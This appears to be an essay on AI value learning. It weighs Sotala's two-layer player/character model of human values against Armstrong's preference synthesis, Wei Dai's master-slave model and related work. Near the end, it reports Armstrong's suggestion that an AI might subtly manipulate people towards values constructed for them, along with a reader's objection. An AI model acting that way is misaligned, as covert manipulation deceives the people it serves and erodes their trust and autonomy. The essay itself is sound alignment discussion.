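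These findings fit Sotala's idea that something stable lies beneath the answers. But the stable attitudes here, a belief in fair treatment and a distrust of Communist countries, both belong to the character. The survey cannot show whether deeper rewards also stayed the same. Armstrong can explain the results with the learned attitudes alone, which requires fewer assumptions. Preference synthesis could include both attitudes as partial preferences, provided that the order of the AI's questions did not affect the weights it measured.

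### The world full of cheesecake

Sotala made up an example in the comments that is harder for Armstrong to answer. A person feels unsafe, and part of their brain has linked cheesecake with safety and unconsciously predicts that enough cheesecake would make the feeling go away. Consciously, the person just believes that there should be as much cheesecake as possible, and has elaborate theories to support this. An AI extracts the person's values and fills the world with cheesecake. The person feels no better, and the theories start to seem hollow.

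A crude version of preference synthesis would produce this outcome. The AI would find a heavily weighted preference for more cheesecake and a meta-preference that endorses it, then extend both to all possible worlds. One of several defences in Armstrong's version is that the person's other preferences count too, and a world full of cheesecake has no room for friends or music. Armstrong makes this argument about an AI that ends all meaningful human contact because contact can be painful. People can easily see that most of their preferences oppose total loneliness, so a very intelligent AI should see it too. The argument rules out the absurd outcome, but not a milder one in which the AI arranges the person's life around cheesecake.

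Armstrong's method also corrects wishes that rest on false beliefs. In his example, someone wants to date a particular person because they believe this will bring happiness and respect. The AI would record happiness and respect as the preferences, and would steer them away from a relationship that would not provide these. If it treated the wish for cheesecake the same way, it would record a wish for safety and look for something that actually made the person feel safe.

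People often imagine that reaching a goal will bring lasting contentment. Under a related rule, Armstrong counts this as a factual error in the preference. The AI can apply the rule by predicting that the person would remain uneasy, without knowing why. But an AI that knew nothing more would discard the cheesecake as a mistaken goal and leave the underlying need for safety unmet.

Correcting the belief is the better remedy, but the AI must first find it. The person in the dating example can probably say what they hope for, but the cheesecake lover cannot. Armstrong's synthesis covers more than conscious wishes. He suggests that aliefs, gut reactions that may conflict with a person's considered beliefs, could count as subconscious partial preferences. People are glad to have some aliefs, such as the fear of touching fire, but may not want others, such as a fear of flying. The synthesis could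 therefore include the link between cheesecake and safety if the AI could detect it.

### Can a short question reach a hidden prediction?

A one-step hypothetical might sometimes be enough. Without leading the person through an argument, the AI could ask, "Would you still want all this cheesecake if you already felt safe?" A sudden loss of interest would reveal the link. The AI would have to guess that safety was relevant, but in Armstrong's idealised version it has a perfect model of the person's brain and can work out the responses to millions of questions without asking them. The person would not need to be able to report the prediction, because Armstrong defines preferences by the mental models that a question brings up, whatever the person says in reply.

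A real AI would have to rely more on what people say, and the cheesecake lover might recite one of the theories. Sotala passes on Qiaochu Yuan's observation that people who are upset because a coworker criticised them may end up crying, during therapy-style work, about a father who never told them he was proud of them. Getting that far can take many steps, strong emotion and someone to guide the conversation. One-step hypotheticals exclude all three, with good reason, because a guide can talk someone into believing a story. But Armstrong's protection against manipulation also rules out one of the main ways to find predictions that people cannot report.

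Armstrong mentions other evidence the AI could use, from moral psychology and much better brain scanning. He also expects the designers to draw on the way people understand one another, since people seem to model themselves and others by similar methods. Sotala's worry applies to this approach. If people mostly see the character, in others as well as in themselves, then an AI that learns to attribute wishes as people do will miss the same things.

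### How much of the objection survives

The objection fails if it means that Armstrong uses only conscious wishes. But Sotala's character also includes unconscious learned strategies, so even a subconscious partial preference belongs to it. Sotala is therefore right that the procedure never draws on the player directly. It is less clear that this is a fault. If generosity really does win admiration, someone who wants to be generous has made no mistake, and the AI has nothing to correct. Sotala explains where the wish came from but doesn't show that it should count for less.

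The objection is most serious when preferences are about to change, as with the woman who learned in childhood that confidence leads to humiliation. If an AI had synthesised her preferences a year before she stood in for her manager, it would have recorded her distaste for confident people and given it extra weight because of her ideal of modesty. Unless the AI found the outdated prediction underneath, it would have locked in a strategy that she was about to abandon.

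Armstrong sees part of this problem. He considers averaging preferences over a longer period, which would smooth out passing urges but leave more room for drift and manipulation. He leaves open how to preserve moral growth once values have become stable. He also notes that, with a good theory of how preferences change, the AI could use a person's preferences at one time as evidence about their preferences at another. Sotala's model could supply that theory if someone made it precise enough to predict such changes. Sotala has therefore identified something the procedure lacks, but the objection doesn't rule out adding it.

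### Armstrong's later work

Armstrong's agenda left rationality among the meta-preferences, as one way of resolving conflicts. In *Toy model #6*, he later made it an explicit part of the process and defined it through one-step hypotheticals about conflicting preferences. He also tried ranking films by hand, mostly using feelings and the first criteria that came to mind. He took the untidy result as evidence that a preference ordering is constructed, with no single clear outcome, though he expected an AI to do it more consistently.

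By 2022 Armstrong was working on concept extrapolation, the problem of extending concepts and values to situations unlike those in which an AI learned them. The AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) gives an easy case: a car in a slightly different colour is still a car. But when the AI's whole way of describing the world changes, it can be unclear what an old concept covers. Armstrong considers this problem central to alignment, and refers to Soares's idea that at some point an AI's capabilities will become much easier to generalise than its values.

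Concept extrapolation addresses the step in Armstrong's agenda that extends partial preferences to new worlds. Armstrong has described the aim as having an AI construct reasonable extensions of human values. This does not answer Sotala's objection, because an AI could correctly extend the concept of cheesecake to every new dessert and still not notice that the person wanted to feel safe.

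## Which layer holds a person's values?

Even if an AI noticed that the cheesecake lover wanted to feel safe, it would have to decide whether to serve the conscious wish, the need behind it, or both. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about philosophy and AI, raised this question in *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* about ten years before Sotala did.

Dai imagines a simple agent with two parts. The master stands for the unconscious mind and wants health, sex, status and power. The slave stands for the conscious mind and controls the agent's actions. It wants pleasure, freedom from pain and whatever else the master has made it want. The master steers the slave by giving it pleasure and pain and by rewriting its goals. For example, the master might make the slave obsessed with number theory as a route to status, then replace that obsession with a passion for politics, which the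 slave would experience as suddenly realising that abstract mathematics is a waste of time.

The model explains how people can sincerely seek power for altruistic reasons and lose their altruism once they have it. It also explains why people want pleasure but refuse wireheading, since a wirehead has little chance of gaining status. Dai sees three options for an AI that extracts this agent's preferences. It could treat the agent as a whole, in which case the master's goals look like the real ones and the slave's look like means to them. It could extract only the slave's preferences, or it could look for a compromise.

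Commenters doubted that the unconscious mind is so strategic. They argued that if it could switch off pain whenever pain served no purpose, torture would not hurt. They also argued that too few people gain status from mathematics for status to explain why so many devote themselves to it. One commenter suggested instead that people tend to become obsessed with whatever their society encourages. This is closer to Sotala's player, which is a learning process with no overall plan.

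### The case for the character

When Sotala asked how to include the player, Byrnes questioned whether leaving it out was a mistake. He argued that what counts as a value is a normative choice, and that people make that choice as characters. He added that, as a character, he did not particularly care what the player wanted.

Byrnes also pointed out that the player could have only a narrow range of values. Only the cortex can represent ideas such as fairness or flourishing, and innate circuits have no built-in connection to them. The player's values would therefore be simple, such as a preference for less pain, or strange, such as preferences about the emotions in our mental simulations of other people. An AI that served only the player's values would ignore most of what people mean by their values.

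Dai also argues for the conscious part on the grounds that perhaps only conscious beings matter morally. But the conscious part's preferences keep changing, so the result would depend on when the AI extracted them. A commenter replied that chance often determines what people want, and that they still want it on reflection. For example, someone who met their partner by accident does not love them less for knowing it.

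The cheesecake lover is different, because discovering where the wish came from might destroy its appeal. Sotala used the example as a reply to Byrnes, but it does not refute him. The cheesecake lover presumably also wants to feel better, which gives the character a reason to let the AI look deeper. The character can have the final say and still need information about the player. Byrnes himself favoured finding out how the player builds the character.

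### What might the player value?

Anyone who thinks that the player's values are the real ones has to say what they are. Sotala considers three lists.

| List | Contents | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| NEDERA, a therapy framework | Nine feelings that people try to avoid: alone, bad, helpless, hopeless, inadequate, insignificant, lost and disoriented, lost and empty, worthless | Therapy practice |
| pjeby, a forum member who helps people with self-image problems | Three judgements of oneself: bad or uncaring, incapable or unworthy, selfish or irresponsible | Work with clients |
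| Self-determination theory | Needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness | A research literature in psychology |

According to pjeby, someone who learns in childhood that forgetting things makes them a bad person may spend years choosing goals to prove otherwise, and find success unsatisfying. He suggests that evolution made these judgements powerful because people who seemed bad, useless or selfish risked being driven out of the group.

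Sotala notes that pjeby's list resembles the nine feelings, but this is weak evidence because both lists come from practitioners interpreting what troubled people tell them. Self-determination theory has firmer support. Psychologists have measured its three needs in many countries and found that people whose needs are met tend to report greater well-being. But people's learning machinery may not optimise for what helps them live well.

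Sotala argues that avoiding bad feelings cannot be the player's only aim, because happy people don't seem to do less than unhappy ones, and people free of guilt may do more than people motivated by it. A better guess is that the player first avoids bad feelings and then pursues things it has associated with good ones. This could include looking after children even when the work is unpleasant.

*Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1* proposes a more general candidate, valence, which is how good or bad a mental state feels. It tentatively suggests that valence reflects the brain's attempt to reduce its prediction errors. Finding a person's values would then be a problem for neuroscience, though the agenda notes that many models fit the same data.

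### Why feelings are not enough

Sotala accepts the lists for the sake of argument but rejects them as an answer. The brain computes feelings, so an AI that aimed only to prevent loneliness could alter a person's brain and leave them without friends. This is wireheading, and aiming for positive feelings has the same problem. Even self-determination theory, as Sotala describes it, concerns a need to *feel* in control. An AI could aim to give people actual control instead, but it would be serving something the player cannot detect directly.

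The brain also learns when to trigger these feelings. A student might feel irresponsible every evening until she finishes an essay. Her brain may produce this guilt because it predicts that guilt will get the essay written. In that case, the guilt is a means to the player's aim, and removing it would not achieve that aim.

The player has no concept of existential risk, and perhaps none of survival, so an AI that served only the player would have no reason to protect people's concerns about either. Those concerns belong to the character, even if the player selected them by criteria the character does not understand.

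Sotala briefly hoped that the player's values would be more definite and stable than the character's, but came to suspect the opposite. Saying that the player has values might make no more sense than saying that a neuron values firing. A commenter observed that we can describe the same process as trying to match a signal to a pattern detector, trying to avoid spiders, or trying to reproduce. Dai gave the master definite goals that an AI could at least try to extract, but Sotala's player may have no such goals.

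### Could an AI satisfy both?

One commenter suggested giving the player pleasure and also satisfying the character's preferences about the world and its own identity. Sotala gave three replies.

The first was that a contented player might stop updating the character. A person who moved house might never form habits that suited the new rooms. Whether this would happen depends on how learning works. The standard rule, which de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, illustrates with a mouse, makes learning depend on the gap δ between what the animal expected and what it found:

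δ = [r + V(s′)] − V(s)

The mouse hears a sound, *s*, and then receives cheese, *s′*, which brings a reward *r* of 1. Nothing further follows, so V(s′) is 0. At first, the sound has no value, so δ is 1 and the sound's value rises to 1. The next time, δ is 1 − 1 = 0, and the mouse learns nothing. If every action brought the same predictable pleasure, a person would also have nothing to learn from, which supports Sotala's worry. But if steady pleasure were added to life's ordinary ups and downs, the person would still be surprised at times and could keep growing.

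Sotala's second reply was that people often ignore available pleasure. Sotala had found mental techniques that reliably brought happiness, didn't bother to use them, and eventually forgot how one of them worked. Some meditators can enter intensely pleasant states called jhanas, but a friend of Sotala's who could do so found that pure bliss became stale and preferred to put the effort into something meaningful. Sotala concludes that the character thinks it is pursuing happiness, but the player is optimising for something else. Sotala acknowledges that these are anecdotes. Another possible explanation is the distinction between liking and wanting, since people can like a state without feeling much urge to seek it.

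The third reply was that the player keeps moving its targets, so nothing satisfies it for long. *Subjective functions* (2025) describes a process that could produce this pattern, in which an agent chooses goals by how much prediction error it expects from pursuing them. Once a goal brings only what the agent predicts, like the mouse's second piece of cheese, it loses this attraction. The paper connects the idea to hedonic adaptation, people's tendency to get used to good fortune. It does not yet offer a practical algorithm, and it leaves open how well expected prediction error explains human goals. If the idea is right, a fixed supply of pleasure would not keep the player content.

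### A hybrid of the two

Sotala ends the post by suggesting that values lie at some hybrid level, with parts of the player and parts of the character, if the two can be separated at all. This is a change from 2016, when Sotala equated values with learned concepts, which would belong to the character.

A usable hybrid must specify which parts count and how much weight each has when they conflict. It must also distinguish correcting a character from replacing it. With the woman who learned to avoid confidence, an AI could protect her ideal of modesty, help her outgrow it, or wait, and Sotala's hybrid gives no guidance on which to choose.

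Dai had similar trouble with compromise, attributing the idea to the economist Robin Hanson and admitting to not understanding the rationale. Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, is more specific about which side should count for more. In a debate about whether happiness or satisfied preferences matter morally, Tomasik explores giving the brain's hedonic subsystems more weight than the subsystems that override them, but leans in the end towards idealised preferences.

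A hybrid of reward and learned value might also leave out any values held in how a learner divides the world into situations and actions, which it has to do before it can assign values to them. Aronowitz (2024) argues in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* that such values can exist. Her example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and became an atheist. Masha rejects the religious rules but still divides her days at sunset and asks herself whether to have meat or dairy for lunch. That question can lead to a different meal than asking whether to have something spicy.

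Aronowitz concludes that Masha still values parts of her former life. One could also call this a leftover habit, which she might drop if someone pointed it out. An AI that asked her to choose between spicy and mild food would replace her way of dividing the options with its own, and so would never find out which explanation is right.

### Are values discovered or constructed?

All these answers assume that values already exist somewhere in the mind. Armstrong does not assume this of the utility function his procedure produces. The procedure constructs the function, and some of the choices involved are arbitrary. Some versions of moral realism hold that there is a correct utility function to discover, but he thinks none of them provides an effective method for finding it, so it would be dangerous to design an AI as if it were making a discovery.

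A commenter on Armstrong's agenda took this further, arguing that preferences exist in the AI's model of a person and not in the person's atoms. On this view, once the designers have chosen a model and a learning procedure, there are no "actual preferences" to check the result against, and the task is to model people as they want to be modelled. Armstrong suggested a milder wording, that people have no *consistent* preferences and the AI should find a good approximation. His version gives the AI more to be wrong about, because he defines partial preferences as features of the brain.

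If values are constructed, designers have to choose which layers to build them from, and they have no hidden fact to check their choice against. They can still choose badly, since the cheesecake lover would be unhappy with the result whether or not a true utility function exists.

People also tend to reject values that someone else assigns to them. Armstrong expects that if an AI announced what a person really preferred, the person would almost inevitably disagree. He suggests involving people in constructing these values and perhaps, if the result seems safe, having the AI subtly manipulate them towards it. A reader objected that people who discovered the manipulation would trust the AI less and might rebel more.

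Alexey Turchin raised the separate problem that the result depends on the model of the mind the designers assume. As Turchin reads it, Armstrong's theory assumes a mind with conscious and unconscious parts that contain partial preferences. A Freudian might instead assume a libido, an ego and a superego. Both models could yield consistent theories of human values, so consistency cannot show which is right. Turchin wants designers to treat the model as a separate input, support it with psychological research and test the results. Armstrong agreed that the two models could lead to different outcomes, but asked whether either would be dramatically wrong.

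Turchin's objection also applies to Sotala's two-layer model, which is one of many possible models. Turchin would rather have an AI follow collective norms, such as laws, than a utility function extracted from one person.

### Reward as evidence

*We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* offers a way to use both layers without treating either as the source of truth. It starts from remarks such as "I thought I wanted this, but it turned out to be dull", which suggest that people have beliefs about their own values and that these beliefs can be wrong. Rewards are the evidence for these beliefs. In Sotala's terms, the player supplies evidence and the character draws conclusions from it.

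In the post's example, a person eats escamoles for the first time, enjoys them, and concludes that they are good. When the person learns that escamoles are ant larvae, they feel disgust and think less of the food. Learning that it is healthy raises their opinion again, without any reward signal. Finally, the person reflects that eating any insect would disgust them, so this disgust is weak evidence about their values.

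Invented numbers show how the last step works. Suppose the person starts with a 20 per cent probability that eating escamoles conflicts with their values. They expect to feel disgust with a probability of 90 per cent if it does and 10 per cent if it doesn't. After the disgust, the probability of a conflict is:

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 69 per cent

But if an inborn aversion makes disgust 90 per cent likely either way, the disgust is no evidence, and the probability stays at 20 per cent.

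A commenter objected that this reasoning works only if there is some fact that the beliefs are about. For example, someone who loves singing may find it meaningless while ill. The illness may be distorting their rewards, or they may value singing only when healthy, and both descriptions fit every reward they will ever receive.

*Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* answers that people can learn about values, which they see only through rewards, as readers learn about a fictional character. Another reply is that values are like the temperature of a gas in a simple model, where measuring every particle still leaves the temperature slightly uncertain. Two people who start from different assumptions could therefore receive similar rewards and never agree about their values. Accepting this reply means accepting much of the objection, because reward alone could not settle such disagreements.

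De Font-Reaulx's 2026 talk gives a more formal version of the idea and compares it with two alternatives. The first is that people pursue innate reward signals. Science and love would then be only means to those signals, and the best life would consist of pressing a button that produces them. The second is that reward consists in achieving acquired goals, such as the flourishing of one's children. But people presumably learn such goals, and learning requires a target, which the goals were supposed to provide. These problems roughly match those of placing a person's values in the player and in the character.

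De Font-Reaulx responds that the mind learns from reward signals but aims at a hidden quantity called basic value. Reward signals are evidence about basic value, much as signals from the retina are evidence about distance. Producing reward signals directly would be like creating an optical illusion to fool oneself, so a rational agent would not do it.

Learning finds the correct values only if the signals are not systematically misleading. In one of the talk's examples, basic value depends on healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar, so the learner never finds the correct values. For a real person, it is unclear what would make healthy eating the true target rather than sugar. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in regulating motivation, and allows that nothing in the world may correspond to it. The theory can explain why people resist wireheading, but an AI would still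 need to know a particular person's hidden target.

### Caring about someone's preferences

In a 2023 post, *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis*, Sotala shifted focus from the person who has preferences to the person trying to satisfy them. Sotala suggests that people have an innate drive to see those they care about get what they want, in the way they would want it. On this hypothesis, people simulate the other person and enjoy the thought of that person's wishes being met. For example, Sotala has no interest in dolls but enjoys the thought of a friend adding to her doll collection, and would want to know if she lost interest in it.

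An AI that follows instructions well must already simulate people to some extent, so Sotala thinks it might be fairly easy to add a component that makes the AI value people getting what they want. Such an AI might not need to choose a layer in advance, because it could keep correcting its picture of the person, as a friend of the cheesecake lover would after noticing that the cheesecake wasn't helping.

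The friend would still have to decide when to go along with a stated wish. Sotala notes that people sometimes override a young child's preferences, assuming the child will later be grateful. The rules for doing this vary between cultures, and none seems objectively correct. Sotala also warns that an AI might serve one person or small group and ignore everyone else, and notes that people understand each other partly because their minds are built alike. A commenter added that kindness may feel simple only because the complex innate circuitry behind it operates outside awareness. The two-layer model gives this objection some support, since in that model people cannot observe the machinery that produces their feelings.
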